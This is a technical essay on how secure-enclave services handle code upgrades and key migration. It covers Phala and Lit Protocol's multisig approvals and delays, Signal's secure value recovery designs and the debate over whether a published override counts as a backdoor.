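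In Phala's *Upgrade Procedures*, the developers build the new version in a test environment, extract its measurements and propose them on the blockchain. A group of signers then approves the change with a Safe, a shared wallet that acts only on a set number of signatures. The new version can get its keys only after a waiting period. The technical work takes a few minutes, and on Google's cloud the application is offline for two or three of them. The approval and the waiting period take up nearly all the rest of the time.

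The contract itself can also be replaceable. Phala advises that the Safe, never a single person's account, should control replacements, and the same wait applies. A person who controlled them alone could install a contract with no signers or waiting period.

A public blockchain also provides the clock that an enclave lacks. An operator cannot shorten a delay because he cannot produce genuine future blocks. He might, however, hide the recent withdrawal of a faulty version by showing the key service an old copy of the chain, unless the service requires fresh blocks.

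Lit Protocol uses dstack's contracts for a hosted service called Chipotle. Its Safe has four signers, of whom two must approve each new program, and there is no delay. An approved change takes effect as soon as the signers execute it. Signers are supposed to check that:

- GitHub's build service made the program from reviewed source code, which a signature in a public log confirms;
- the hash in the proposal matches one they compute from the configuration file;
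- somebody has reviewed the differences from the previous version.

Two careful signers would catch a colleague who tried to substitute different code. But the second check confirms only which program the hash refers to. The link from that program to its source depends on GitHub, so an attacker who corrupted the build service could deceive both signers.

Lit Protocol claims that no single party can push code to the enclave. But it also calls the Safe multisig wallet "Lit-controlled", so the rule mainly stops individual employees from acting alone. The company can still replace the code if it directs two of the signers. With four independent signers, the risk would be 1.4% for capture and 0.37% for deadlock. Requiring only two signatures prioritizes quick repair over protection from the signers.

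A separate Safe, which Phala controls under a 2-of-3 rule, decides which operating system images and key services are acceptable. Because the operating system runs beneath the application, a malicious image could misreport which application it was running and obtain Lit's keys. If that attack works and all seven signers are independent, there is about a 2.1% chance that at least one of the two groups is captured. Users who read only Lit's contract would not learn about Phala's group.

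Another weakness is that old versions can stay approved. Lit's operators can return to any earlier program without a vote as long as it is still on the list. This helps after a failed release, but it also lets them restart a version with a known vulnerability until two signers remove it. Phala's procedure likewise treats removing old measurements as an optional last step. Withdrawing code doesn't need the same threshold as adding it. Letting any one signer withdraw a version would block vulnerable code faster, but it would also let one signer interrupt the service.

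Customers who want stricter rules can run Chipotle themselves, with their own contract, signers and delay. A new release from Lit then does not take effect on their deployment until their signers approve it.

### What a delay buys and what it costs

A delay gives outsiders time to inspect an approved program and leave if they don't like it. They can inspect it only if the build is reproducible and the developers publish the source code when the delay begins.

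Leaving takes time too. If $D$ is the delay, $N$ the time users need to notice and understand a change, and $W$ the time a withdrawal takes, a user can get out only if

$$N + W < D$$

*The Stages Framework* (2025), L2BEAT's rating scheme for rollups, sets how long users must have to exit before an upgrade takes effect. At its middle level, a council with a threshold of at least 75% may upgrade immediately, but anyone else must give users seven days. The highest level requires at least 30 days and allows instant upgrades only for bugs that the system itself has detected.

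A vote on Secret Network can give coin holders little notice of an upgrade. A normal vote lasts seven days. Secret3's *Upcoming Secret Network 1.26 Upgrade* (2026) gave the first timetable for the August upgrade, which set the change for five minutes after voting closed. According to Blockworks, staked coins take 21 days to withdraw, so even a holder who objected on the first day of voting could not have left in time. An expedited vote takes one day but needs 66.7% of the votes instead of a simple majority, so a faster decision at least requires broader agreement.

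Many enclaves are harder to leave than the custody company, whose customers can transfer their coins to another service. A person who has filed a complaint with EConfidante cannot remove it from the ledger, though a user who has deposited a password can at least change it.

A participant in the discussion of SCRT Labs' request proposed letting contracts opt out of a move to new code, as a defence even against a majority of the validators. SCRT Labs replied that an enclave with the seed can do anything, so this would require a completely different way of encrypting data. The participant then suggested arranging the keys in a tree, with the seed at the root and each contract at a leaf. To drop one contract, the enclave would delete the root and keep only the branches that do not lead to that contract. It could then pass those branches to its successor, which would be unable to read the dropped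 contract's data. This would work only if the operators could not restore an older sealed file that still contained the root.

A delay leaves a known flaw open for longer. Publishing the new source code before the upgrade takes effect can make this worse, because attackers can compare it with the old code to find out what the repair fixes. In February 2026, the Scroll rollup received a report of a missing check that could have stopped it from finalising transactions. Its security council installed the repair on 23 February (Scroll Security Council, *Scroll Mainnet Emergency Upgrade on 2026-02-23*, 2026). A 30-day delay would have left the flaw open until late March.

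A rough comparison shows how large the cost can be. Let $c$ be the yearly chance that the signers approve a harmful program, $s$ the share of users who would escape it during the delay, $u$ the number of urgent flaws a year, and $a$ the daily chance that someone exploits a flaw while the repair is waiting. If an attack of either kind costs the remaining users everything, the delay is worthwhile only if

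$$c\,s > u\,a\,D$$

Suppose half the users would escape, there is one urgent flaw a year, the daily risk is 1% and the delay is seven days. The right side is 0.07. With five independent signers and a 3-of-5 rule, $c$ is 0.0012 and the left side is 0.0006, so the delay does over a hundred times more harm than good. Even with $c = 0.05$, for signers who all depend on one company, the left side is only 0.025. These inputs are invented, and a service with well-tested code could easily have a much lower $u$. But a delay can do more harm than good, which is why designers look for some way to stop an attack while the repair is waiting.

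### Freezing quickly and replacing slowly

The common compromise lets a few signers freeze the service immediately but requires approval from a larger number, followed by a delay, before new code takes effect. Buterin suggests letting any single council member delay withdrawals for one or two weeks, in answer to the objection that six of eight signatures may be too hard to collect in time.

Apply the compromise to the custody company, with five signers. Any one of them can freeze outgoing transfers for 14 days. Replacing the code takes three signatures and a seven-day wait. When the thief starts emptying accounts, one signer freezes transfers within minutes. The developers then have a week to write the repair and collect three signatures before the delay has to begin. In general, with $F$ for the length of the freeze and $A$ for the time needed to prepare and approve a repair, the plan works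 if

$$F \geq A + D$$

If the freeze lasted only five days, transfers would resume before the repair could take effect, and the thief would return.

A single signer's power to freeze is easy to abuse. With $p = 0.05$, the chance that an attacker controls at least one of five signers is 23%. The attacker could not take customers' money this way but could block their access to it. If each signer can freeze the service only once, all five together could interrupt it for at most 70 days. That risk may be tolerable for a service that holds savings, but if people need the service every day to unlock their devices, a two-week freeze could do more damage than the bug.

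The compromise has a more serious problem when the signers are corrupt. Three of them could approve a program that steals the signing key. Customers would then have seven days to move their money, but one of the three could freeze transfers, so customers would see the theft coming and be unable to move anything. The malicious program would take over at the end of the seven days, with the freeze still in force.

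Stopping the seven-day clock during a freeze would also delay an honest repair until after the freeze ended, giving the thief from the first case another week. An enclave cannot tell the two cases apart, since both consist of a freeze followed by three valid signatures. The company could let customers withdraw during a freeze, but only to an address they registered well in advance. Customers could then still get their money away from corrupt signers, and a thief with a stolen password could not redirect it. This would not help if the bug also affected withdrawals to registered addresses.

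A policy could also exempt a repair from the delay if a much larger group approves it, for example all five signers instead of three. An attacker would then need all five keys to skip the delay. Honest signers would often fail to get all five approvals, but they could still use the slow route and the freeze.

Buterin's *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap* proposes making fast replacement safer by giving the enclave less power. An enclave, a cryptographic proof system and a challenge system, in which outsiders can dispute false claims, each check a rollup's results. A result becomes final immediately if the enclave and the proof system both support it. If only one of them does, the result becomes final after seven days, and only if the challenge system also clearly favours it. A security council may replace the enclave's code with no delay. Corrupt council members could install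 an enclave that approves anything, but that enclave could not make a false result final on its own. This works for public results, which a second system can check without knowing any secret, but no second system can undo the leak of a signing key or a stored complaint.

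## Secure value recovery: systems built without an operator override

The messaging service Signal stores secrets for its users in enclaves, through a service it calls secure value recovery (SVR). The enclaves' code provides no way for anyone, even Signal's staff, to move those secrets to different code, whether through special signers, a security council or an emergency route. A user who loses a phone recovers the secret by typing a short PIN into a new one, and anyone else gets only a few guesses at the PIN.

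### A short PIN in front of a strong key

Signal encrypts messages end to end, so only the users' devices have the keys. Someone whose only phone breaks would lose their contact list, settings and group memberships unless there was a copy elsewhere. Signal can store an encrypted copy, but the user then needs a key that isn't lost with the phone. A random phrase of 12 words would be strong enough, but few people would memorise it. A four-digit PIN is easy to remember but has only 10,000 possible values, so a thief with the encrypted copy could try them all within minutes.

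Signal's answer combines the PIN with a random number that an enclave guards, as jlund explained in *Technology Preview for secure value recovery* (2019). The phone runs the PIN through Argon2, a deliberately slow function, to get a 32-byte value $K$. It also generates 32 random bytes, $c_2$. With HMAC for a keyed hash function, it then computes

$$\text{auth} = \text{HMAC}(K, \text{"Auth Key"}), \qquad c_1 = \text{HMAC}(K, \text{"Master Key Encryption"})$$

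$$\text{master key} = \text{HMAC}(c_1, c_2)$$

The phone checks the enclave's attestation and sends the enclave $\text{auth}$ and $c_2$. A new phone can recompute $\text{auth}$ and $c_1$ from the PIN, but it must get $c_2$ from the enclave. The enclave releases $c_2$ only to someone who presents the right $\text{auth}$, and refuses after a fixed number of wrong attempts. The preview uses five attempts as an example, and Signal (2023) sets the limit at ten in its iPhone code. Ten guesses at a random four-digit PIN have a 0.1% chance of success.

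If someone breaks the enclave and reads $c_2$, the master key is only as strong as the PIN. A user who chooses a random 12-word phrase instead of a PIN doesn't need the enclave's protection.

### Counting guesses on machines that can fail

SVR enclaves never seal their data, because restoring an old sealed file would reset the guess count. They keep the data in protected memory. A power cut erases that memory, so several machines have to hold copies.

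The copies give a dishonest operator another way to get more guesses. If the main machine sent updates to the others without waiting for them to reply, the operator could start 1,000 copies, cut each one off from the updates and use ten guesses on each. Those 10,000 guesses would be enough to try every four-digit PIN. The 2019 design prevents this with Raft, an established protocol in which a majority of the machines must record each change before it takes effect, so a copy cut off from the majority cannot answer. A new machine may join only if its MRENCLAVE matches.

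Ordinary Raft is still vulnerable to an attacker with physical access to a server, who can put older encrypted pages back into its memory while it is running. Connell, Fang and colleagues at Signal and the University of California, Berkeley, describe a hardened version in *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System*, presented at the OSDI conference in 2024. Each log entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so a machine can detect that another machine's history differs from its own. The machines also confirm each entry in two rounds, first acknowledging it and then promising never to delete it.

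The hardened version also requires more than a simple majority. If a cluster has $m$ machines and up to $s$ of them may have had their memory rolled back, every decision needs

$$q = \left\lfloor \frac{m+s}{2} \right\rfloor + 1$$

machines. Signal's production clusters have $m = 7$ and $s = 2$, so $q = 5$. As with ROTE's helpers, any two such groups overlap, here in at least three machines, so the correct count survives two rollbacks. In exchange, the cluster tolerates only two crashed machines, while ordinary Raft would tolerate three.

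### Three generations and the one in use

Signal replaced the first version of its software with a second, SVR2, and made the old code repository read-only in October 2023, according to Signal's *Secure Value Recovery Service (Beta)*. SVR2 still runs on Intel's SGX, and it uses the hardened version of Raft. In its project description, Signal gives three reasons for the change: a newer form of SGX attestation, automatic recovery from crashes, and processors with hundreds of gigabytes of enclave memory, which let one group of machines serve everyone.

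SVR3 was meant to end the dependence on SGX by splitting each secret across three kinds of enclave. By the time of the OSDI paper, Signal had deployed an initial version to millions of users and was still deploying the full system. According to Signal's *Releases*, support for production SVR3 enclaves was added in version 0.49.0 of its client library, the shared code that Signal's apps use for encryption and connections.

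Signal then withdrew SVR3. The March 2025 notes for version 0.67.4 include the line "Completely remove SVR3 support" but give no reason. They appear in *Releases*, published by Beeper, a company that maintains its own copy of the library. Two months later, version 0.71.0 added new SVR2 enclaves for production.

Signal's *SVRAuthCredentialStorage.swift* (2023), which was still in the iPhone app's code in April 2026, stores login credentials for SVR2 and no other version. The abstract of Connell's 2026 talk, *Forward Secrecy for Signal Secure Backups*, describes secure value recovery as the current system for account recovery but does not name the version. Account recovery in 2026 therefore very probably runs on SVR2, without the protection against an SGX failure that the OSDI paper describes. SVR3 is still worth studying because it is the most fully documented design of this kind, and its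 rules for changing code do not depend on having three kinds of hardware.

### Three kinds of enclave in three clouds

SVR3 has one cluster of SGX enclaves at Microsoft Azure, one of AMD SEV-SNP machines at Google Cloud and one of Nitro enclaves at AWS. Connell and colleagues call each cluster a trust domain. The clusters never communicate with one another. Signal operates all three, but an attacker would need to break three different products to obtain the secrets.

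For every user, each cluster $i$ generates its own key $k_i$. Recovery then works as follows:

1. The user proves control of the phone number with a code sent by text message. Signal's authentication server issues a token, which lets the new phone contact the clusters and check their attestations.
2. The phone converts the PIN into a point $P$ on an elliptic curve, multiplies it by a random number $r$ and sends $rP$ to each cluster.
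3. Each cluster adds one to the user's count, multiplies the point by its key and returns $k_i r P$.
4. The phone divides out $r$, which leaves $k_i P$, and uses the results from the clusters to reconstruct the secret.

Cryptographers call steps 2 to 4 an oblivious pseudorandom function. The random factor hides the PIN, so a cluster cannot determine the PIN or whether it was correct. This improves on the 2019 design, in which anyone who broke into the enclave could take the stored $\text{auth}$ and test PINs against it. A PIN found this way could also expose a user's other accounts or devices, since many people use the same PIN elsewhere.

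Because a cluster cannot distinguish right guesses from wrong ones, it counts both and deletes $k_i$ after $u$ uses. A phone that still has the secret can reset the count by making a new backup.

### The bound on guesses

Connell and colleagues describe the general case with $n$ clusters, where the secret stays safe if an attacker controls at most $t$ of them. One guess then needs answers from $t+1$ clusters. All the clusters together give at most $nu$ answers before they delete their keys, so the number of complete guesses is at most

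$$\left\lfloor \frac{nu}{t+1} \right\rfloor$$

Signal chose $n = 3$ and $t = 2$, which gives $\lfloor 3u/3 \rfloor = u$, so an attacker gets ten guesses when the limit is ten.

The proof assumes that every cluster stops after $u$ answers, but a cluster under an attacker's control may not. If $t$ clusters answer without limit, each guess needs only one answer from the remaining clusters, and the attacker gets $(n-t)u$ guesses. For $n = 3$ and $u = 10$, the choices compare as follows:

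| $t$ | Clusters needed for recovery | Guesses if all clusters keep the limit | Guesses if $t$ clusters ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any one | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | Any two | 15 | 20 |
| 2 | All three | 10 | 10 |

Only Signal's choice gives an attacker who controls some of the clusters no extra guesses, but it also means that users need all three clusters to recover anything. If each is unavailable 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, recovery fails about 0.3% of the time. With $t = 1$, it would fail about 0.0003% of the time. An outage only delays recovery, but if one cluster permanently loses its data, the keys in the other two are useless. Like a 3-of-3 quorum compared with a 2-of-3 quorum, Signal's design is harder to capture but easier to deadlock.

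An attacker who controls all three clusters has the keys but must still guess the PIN to get the secret. He can test PINs on his own computers without any limit, so he would quickly find a four-digit PIN.

The guess limit also applies to each user separately. Someone inside Signal who controlled the authentication server could try ten PINs on every account. With 50 million users and random four-digit PINs, about 50,000 guesses would succeed. The real number would be higher because people choose predictable PINs. The attack would also use up every user's guesses, so users would probably notice that recovery had stopped working. Connell and colleagues state that SVR3 does not defend against Signal denying the service.

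Using three clouds costs more than using one, but the amounts are small. A test system for 10 million users cost $2,110 a month, or $0.0025 per user per year. Connell and colleagues estimated that a production system for more than 500 million users would cost $37,663 a month, or about $0.0009 per user per year. Storing a secret took 365 milliseconds on average, and recovering one took nearly the same time. Waiting for the servers took about 69% of that time, and checking attestations took 30%. Cost and speed alone are unlikely to explain why Signal withdrew the system, though running three different platforms may have taken a lot of staff time.

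### Moving a secret to new code through the user's phone

An SVR enclave shares data only with enclaves that have the same measurement. Unlike EConfidante's designers, Signal made no exception for upgrades, so the old enclaves can never pass their contents to a corrected version. The secret takes a different route:

1. Signal starts a separate set of servers with the new code.
2. It releases a new version of the app that accepts the new measurement. The accepted measurements, platform versions and cluster settings are part of the app's code, and the app ends the connection if a server has any others.
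3. After updating, each user's app takes the secret from the phone's own storage. If the secret is not there, the app recovers it from the old servers.
4. The app checks the new servers' attestations and stores the secret with them.

A new release takes about 90 days to reach all users, so Signal has to run both the old and new servers for that long. The client library's history fits this pattern. According to Signal's *Releases*, version 0.36.0 added new SVR2 enclaves and version 0.41.0 retired old ones.

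Signal's secure value recovery service can replace all its code without a transfer function because most users have another copy of the secret on their phones. EConfidante could not rely on such copies, because a complainant may have deleted the complaint long ago.

Some repairs, such as updates to the processor's microcode (its internal low-level program), don't change the measurement but do require a restart, which erases the enclave's memory. Signal therefore adds patched machines to the cluster one at a time, lets them copy the data and then switches off the old ones.

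Moving secrets through phones is slow. If researchers find a bug in the enclave code that lets an attacker read other people's secrets, Signal can publish a repair the same day, but the faulty servers will still hold the secrets of everyone who has not updated. Signal can leave those servers running for up to 90 days, or switch them off and destroy any secrets that have not moved. While the old and new services overlap, a user's secret may be on both. Unless the app deletes the old copy, an attacker then gets ten guesses on each service, or 20 in total.

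### Who loses data when a deployment fails

Switching off a deployment does little harm to most users, because their phones still have the secret and the app can store it again once a service is working. Users lose data only if they lose their phones shortly before or after the failure and have not yet stored the secret with the new servers.

Suppose one user in twenty needs to recover a secret each year, and a failed service takes a week to replace. Then roughly 0.1% of users, or 48,000 out of 50 million, would need recovery during that week and would lose the settings, contacts and groups that the secret protected. These inputs are invented, and a longer replacement time would increase the number in proportion.

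Signal deliberately accepts data loss. "We'll happily discard every secret in the system rather than expose one," Signal writes in the project's description. If three of a cluster's seven machines crash at once, the remaining four still have complete copies of the data, but they are one short of the quorum of five needed to answer a request or admit a replacement. An operator with an override could tell the four to continue, but the system has no override, so the data in that cluster is lost.

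Signal cannot reset a forgotten PIN, so the app asks users to re-enter it from time to time to help them remember it. Users who forget it but still have their phone can choose a new PIN and make a new backup.

Users probably have more to lose under this policy now that Signal offers backups of whole conversations. Connell describes a new deployment of secure value recovery for these backups, which stores a separate random value for each one. The phone mixes this value into the backup's encryption key and overwrites the stored value when it makes the next backup, so that a thief who later learns the user's main key cannot open old copies. But if the enclaves lose the value, a user without a phone presumably could not open the current backup.

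### The app as a way round the enclave

Signal's enclaves have no override. Nobody can order them to release a stored secret, and no vote or signature can make them accept a successor. However, Signal also writes the app, which contains the list of measurements that users' phones trust.

This gives Signal the same power as any vendor that updates its clients' lists. If a court or an intruder forced it to publish an app that accepts a malicious enclave, each phone that installed the app would send its secret there. Even without a malicious enclave, a malicious app could read the secret from the phone's storage and send it anywhere, or record the PIN as the user typed it. A user who has lost a phone is no safer, since recovery begins with installing the current app and entering the PIN.

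Connell and colleagues acknowledge that SVR3 relies on the trustworthiness of the client code Signal releases, and they point out that this code is open source. Publishing the source helps only if somebody reads it and the app in the store was compiled from it.

Signal's power over the app is still much weaker than an override inside the enclave would be. EConfidante's special signers could open every stored complaint at once, but Signal can reach a secret only through a device that has installed a malicious release. Such a release takes weeks to spread and leaves copies on millions of phones for researchers to examine. It can't reach the stored secrets of users who have stopped updating or lost their phones. The difference is considerable for the whole user base, but it may be small for a single person under investigation, because the investigators need only one phone to update.

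### Objections from 2020 and what changed

When Signal began asking users to set PINs in 2020, the cryptographer Matthew Green raised two objections, one about replication and one about consent.

The enclaves have to copy their data to new machines, or a crash would destroy it. An existing enclave sends the whole database to any machine that proves it is running the same code on a genuine Intel processor. Green pointed out that an attacker needs only one attestation key from one processor to forge that proof. With the help of someone inside Signal, the attacker could pass off an ordinary program as an SVR enclave and receive every user's data in readable form. Researchers had extracted SGX attestation keys twice by then.

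The hardened version of Raft protects the guess count against machines whose memory an attacker has rolled back, but it does not stop a false enclave with a valid attestation, which looks like an honest new member and gets a full copy. SVR3 would have limited the damage because each cluster copied data only within itself. A stolen Intel key would have given the attacker the keys of the SGX cluster and nothing from the other two. With SVR3 gone, Green's objection applies to SVR2 almost as it did to the original, and the main protection left for users is a long passphrase.

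Green also objected that Signal had not given people a real choice. The app first reminded users to create a PIN and eventually blocked access until they did, without clearly explaining that this would upload their contacts. Green argued that such pressure leads to weak PINs, and admitted that he had picked the simplest one the app would accept. Signal responded during the dispute by adding an option to disable the PIN.

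Signal went further with message backups, which are off by default and depend on a 64-character recovery key, according to its announcement as quoted in *Secure Signal Backups*. An attacker who broke the enclaves and read the stored random values would still need that key to read anyone's messages. A user who loses both the phone and the key cannot recover the messages, so this design is more demanding for users than a PIN.

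### Recovery modules at Apple, Google and WhatsApp

Other large companies also put a guess counter in protected hardware, but they use specialised devices instead of enclaves on general-purpose processors. Connell and colleagues briefly compare these systems. Apple protects iCloud data with hardware security modules (HSMs), which are tamper-resistant devices built to store keys. Google uses secure microcontrollers for Android backups, and WhatsApp protects message histories with HSMs in several locations.

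WhatsApp's system is the closest to Signal's. Its HSMs use ordinary Raft to agree on the count, which saves a round of communication compared with the hardened version. It handles the PIN or password with OPAQUE, a protocol in which a phone and a server agree on a session key without the server seeing the password. SVR3 doesn't need a session key, so it can use a simpler protocol. WhatsApp also keeps its database encrypted outside the secure hardware. This is cheaper than holding everything in memory, but it makes the key that encrypts the database a single point of failure.

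Each of the three companies depends on a single type of hardware, as does SVR2. A specialised module runs much less code than a server processor and shares nothing with other programs, so it should be harder to attack. But if someone finds a flaw, it affects every user's secret.

Whether such a module has an operator override depends on who can change its firmware, the program built into the device. A company that can install any firmware it signs has the same power as the holder of an enclave's signing key. The company can give up that power by destroying the credentials that authorise changes. If it does so before users deposit anything, nobody can later be forced to weaken the guess limit, but nobody can repair a bug either. The company would instead have to install new modules and have users' phones store their secrets again, as Signal does with new enclaves.

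A less drastic rule is to let new firmware use a stored secret only after the user has entered the passcode. The old firmware must check the passcode, because malicious new firmware would skip the check. This is easiest in a chip inside one person's phone. A module in a data centre serves many users who will enter their passcodes at different times, or never, so it has to run the old and new firmware side by side or keep each user's secret locked to the old version until that user enters their passcode.

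Companies could also divide the secret among independent organisations. Juicebox, a recovery protocol that Connell and colleagues discuss, does this so that no single operator controls enough shares to recover the secret. They considered this approach for Signal but concluded that reliable and trustworthy partners were expensive and hard to find. They chose different hardware in different clouds instead, so Signal still operated every cluster and wrote the app that connects to them.

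## When a disclosed override counts as a backdoor

Signal's enclaves have no override, but EConfidante's special leases, Secret Network's emergency upgrade and Lit Protocol's wallet of four signers are all ways to move secrets to new code. Their designers have described these rules publicly. Nearly everyone would call the overrides backdoors if they had been kept hidden. Whether they still count as backdoors once published depends partly on how "backdoor" is defined and partly on the override itself, including who holds the keys and whether users can leave.

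### What the definitions require

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) mainly defines a backdoor as "an undocumented way of gaining access to computer system". By this definition, a documented override is not a backdoor. The entry leaves open who must be able to read the documentation, which matters if a company shows it only to its auditors. NIST's second meaning, a malicious program that listens for commands on a network port, has little to do with overrides.

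Secrecy matters less in some other definitions. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* includes an older US government wording, "typically unauthorized hidden software or hardware mechanism used to circumvent security controls". The word "typically" allows for public backdoors. The same glossary quotes a 2020 definition from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body set up by the US Congress: "an intentionally designed vulnerability that enables access to a computer system". This covers a published override only if the override is a vulnerability, which its designers would deny. *Backdoor (computing)*, from the technology publisher TechTarget, describes a way into a system that bypasses its "customary security mechanisms", and expressly includes mechanisms that let governments read encrypted data.

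*Backdoors* (Thomas and Francillon, 2018) defines the term more exactly. It describes a system as a finite state machine, which is a set of states and the conditions for moving between them. It compares the system the developer had in mind, the system that runs, and the system the user expects. A backdoor is a deliberate construct that gives access to otherwise privileged functions or information. At least part of it is present in the developer's version and the running one, but it is absent from the user's.

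Every backdoor, in their account, has an input source, a trigger, a payload and a privileged state. One of their real examples is a D-Link router that skipped its password check if the visitor's browser identified itself with a certain string of characters. (Read backwards, the string includes "joel backdoor".) EConfidante's proposed override has the same four parts:

| | D-Link router | EConfidante's proposed override |
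|---|---|---|
| Input source | A network connection | A request for the shared key |
| Trigger | The browser's name matches a stored string | The request includes enough special leases |
| Payload | The router skips the password check | The old enclave sends the key to different code |
| Privileged state | The visitor has a legitimate user's access | The new program can decrypt every complaint |
| Do users expect it? | No | Yes, if they know the rule |

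Only the last row separates them. Thomas and Francillon call a deliberate construct that users expect, such as an administrator's login, "standard privileged access". They also point out that users' expectations differ. EConfidante's override could therefore be a backdoor for a complainant who has read only that management cannot retrieve the key, and standard access for one who has read the appendix.

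Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, proposes three tests, all of which a mechanism must meet:

- Intent: it behaves in a way that subverts the purposes disclosed to the computer's owner.
- Consent: it is active without the owner's consent. Consent does not count if someone compelled it or if the owner cannot revoke it.
- Access: an undisclosed party can control it.

An enclave keeps out the machine's owner, so the tests make sense here only if "owner" means the person whose secret the enclave holds. With that change, a published override usually counts as legitimate because the people who control it are known. Zdziarski does not treat legitimacy in this sense as approval. He writes that if a government openly took control of a company's software updates, the result would be "much worse than a backdoor" because it would be a surveillance tool.

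Zdziarski is also strict about what counts as disclosure. The Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed in the 1990s, encrypted messages but had a built-in way for law enforcement to decrypt them. The press had reported this, but the manual for AT&T's Clipper telephone did not mention it. He therefore classes the mechanism in that telephone as a backdoor, and argues that a plain warning in the manual could have changed that classification. By the same standard, publishing an override in a source-code repository may not be enough if the app's users are told something else.

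### Three properties behind one word

People call a path a "backdoor" when it is hidden, when a single party can use it alone, or when those it affects have not accepted it. The D-Link path had all three properties, but many overrides have only one or two.

An override path can be hidden from some people and not from others. Whether one party can use it alone depends on who controls the keys, which may not be clear from the number of keys. Acceptance is the hardest of the three to establish. It requires at least that people know about the path, have a reasonable alternative, and can withdraw later, so they may well know about a path without accepting it.

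Each of the usual safeguards addresses one property of an override. Publishing the code makes the override less hidden but leaves the same people in control. Requiring a quorum of independent signers prevents one party from acting alone, even if users have never heard of the signers. Delaying the override and giving users a way to leave before it takes effect lets them refuse it. A designer who responds to a backdoor accusation with "it's open source" or "it takes three signatures" may therefore be answering a different complaint from the users'.

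In ordinary usage, "backdoor" can include a disclosed override. Zdziarski reports that most people regard the Clipper chip as the classic backdoor, although its purpose was public knowledge and the government split its database of keys between two agencies. The cryptographer Matt Blaze, in a discussion reported by the National Academies, said that the database "amplified the risks extraordinarily" even though it was split. He objected that the system claimed to encrypt messages from end to end but did not.

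### The case that publication changes nothing

The argument for calling a disclosed override a backdoor has four premises:

1. The service tells users that nobody can do a certain thing with their secrets.
2. The override lets its holders do that thing.
3. Publishing the override removes neither the holders' ability nor the risk that someone will steal their keys or force them to act.
4. A path that defeats the promised protection is a backdoor, whoever knows about it.

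*Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) provides most of the evidence for the third premise. Fifteen specialists in computing or security wrote it in response to demands that police be able to read encrypted data when they have legal authority. The specialists object to the access mechanism because it weakens security for everyone, but they take no issue with lawful surveillance as such.

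One reason is that someone has to keep the keys. Many services now delete each encryption key after use so that a thief who breaks in later cannot read earlier messages. Keeping a key for the authorities would undo this, and anyone who stole it would have the same access as the authorities. Another reason is complexity, since each added function can interact with others in unforeseen ways. When the NSA tested telephone switches with mandatory wiretapping functions, it found security problems in every one.

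Outsiders have used such functions too. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown parties used the lawful-access interface of a Vodafone Greece telephone switch to listen to 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. Publishing a design does not reliably prevent such failures. Cisco's design for lawful interception had been public for several years when an IBM researcher pointed out in 2010 that it was insecure. By then, several European carriers had built insecure versions.

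The first premise is the easiest to attack. A service can include the exception in its promise: "Nobody can read your complaint unless six of these eight people approve new code." The override then doesn't contradict the promise. Defenders of the premise can reply that companies often advertise the simple promise and publish the exception elsewhere. EConfidante's introduction promises that even a malicious management cannot retrieve the key, but the qualification about upgrades is in a footnote. The premise therefore has to be checked for each service by comparing what users are likely to read with what the code allows.

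Signers who can replace the code can approve a program that does whatever the old one forbade, so a designer cannot refute the second premise by saying that the override exists only for repairs. That objection does work for some narrower powers. For example, a signer who can only freeze transfers cannot take anyone's money, so a freeze breaks a promise only if the company guaranteed uninterrupted access.

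The third premise faces a more serious objection. Abelson and colleagues were discussing access that thousands of police agencies would want quickly and often. They write that this need for speed would make it impractical to keep keys offline or split them among several holders, as engineers normally would with such valuable credentials. An enclave's signers may approve one upgrade a year, so they can do both, and the risk of theft should be far lower than in the systems Abelson and colleagues describe.

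That is a good reason not to apply their findings to every quorum, but the reduction in risk comes mostly from how the signers keep their keys, and little of it comes from publication. Splitting keys also creates new problems, as *Crypto Front Door Everyone Welcome* (Caudill, 2015) argues about similar proposals for government access. Someone has to divide and register the keys correctly, the registry becomes a target, and a person who checks the paperwork carelessly can release a key to the wrong people.

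Legal compulsion is harder to prevent by design. In February 2016 the FBI sought a court order to make Apple help it bypass the security of Apple's own firmware. The dispute was partly about whether a court could make a company create a tool for this. If an override already exists, the signers need only use it, and a court can use a published list of their names to decide whom to summon.

The fourth premise may seem too broad. Almost every computer has an administrator who can read its files and a way to install updates, and calling all of these backdoors would make the word useless as a warning. Defenders of the premise can reply that an administrator's login breaks no promise, whereas a way around protection that a company advertises as absolute does. This limit is sensible, but it makes the whole argument depend on the first premise. The argument is strong when a company promises more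 than its code delivers, but weak when the company states the exception plainly.

### The case that a published rule bypasses nothing

The opposing argument can be put in three premises:

1. The override is part of the published code that the measurement covers.
2. Users who check the measurement and then deposit a secret have accepted that code, including the override.
3. A path is a backdoor only if it bypasses the protection that users accepted.

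An override that works exactly as the published rule describes therefore isn't a backdoor.

James Comey, then director of the FBI, made a similar argument about police access in *Going Dark*, a speech at the Brookings Institution (Comey, 2014). He called it a misconception that lawful interception needs a back door. "We want to use the front door, with clarity and transparency," he said, adding that the law should provide clear guidance. He also argued that companies should build in interception when they design a system, because good enough encryption might make it impossible to add later, a constraint that enclave designers also face.

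But the enclave argument relies on each user's choice to deposit a secret, while Comey relied on legislation and court orders for his front door. He wanted the same standard to apply to all communication services, so a user who objected to the door could not choose a provider without one. Voters may have approved the arrangement through their representatives, but individual users may still not have consented.

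The openness he proposed also covered only the existence of the access. Police would normally not tell the person under surveillance when they used it. Abelson and colleagues, who quote his speech at length, note that such features are hard to test because their typical use is secret.

The first premise is false if the list of signers is in a file that the measurement does not cover, or if nobody can reproduce the build. Developers can fix both faults, but the measured code would still contain only the signers' public keys. Users cannot tell from those whether five keys belong to five independent people, so they still need a trustworthy statement of who the signers are.

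Most of the difficulty lies in the second premise. Few users read source code, and their apps usually check the measurement without asking them. A defender can answer that people reasonably rely on experts for many decisions, so not everyone needs to read the code if independent reviewers have described the override in plain language and the app shows users a summary.

That reply is weaker for people who have no alternative or who learn about the override after depositing a secret they cannot withdraw. It doesn't work at all for people who never used the service. A complaint in EConfidante, for example, names someone who has accepted neither the code nor the signers, even if the complainant has, and a malicious upgrade could publish the accusation.

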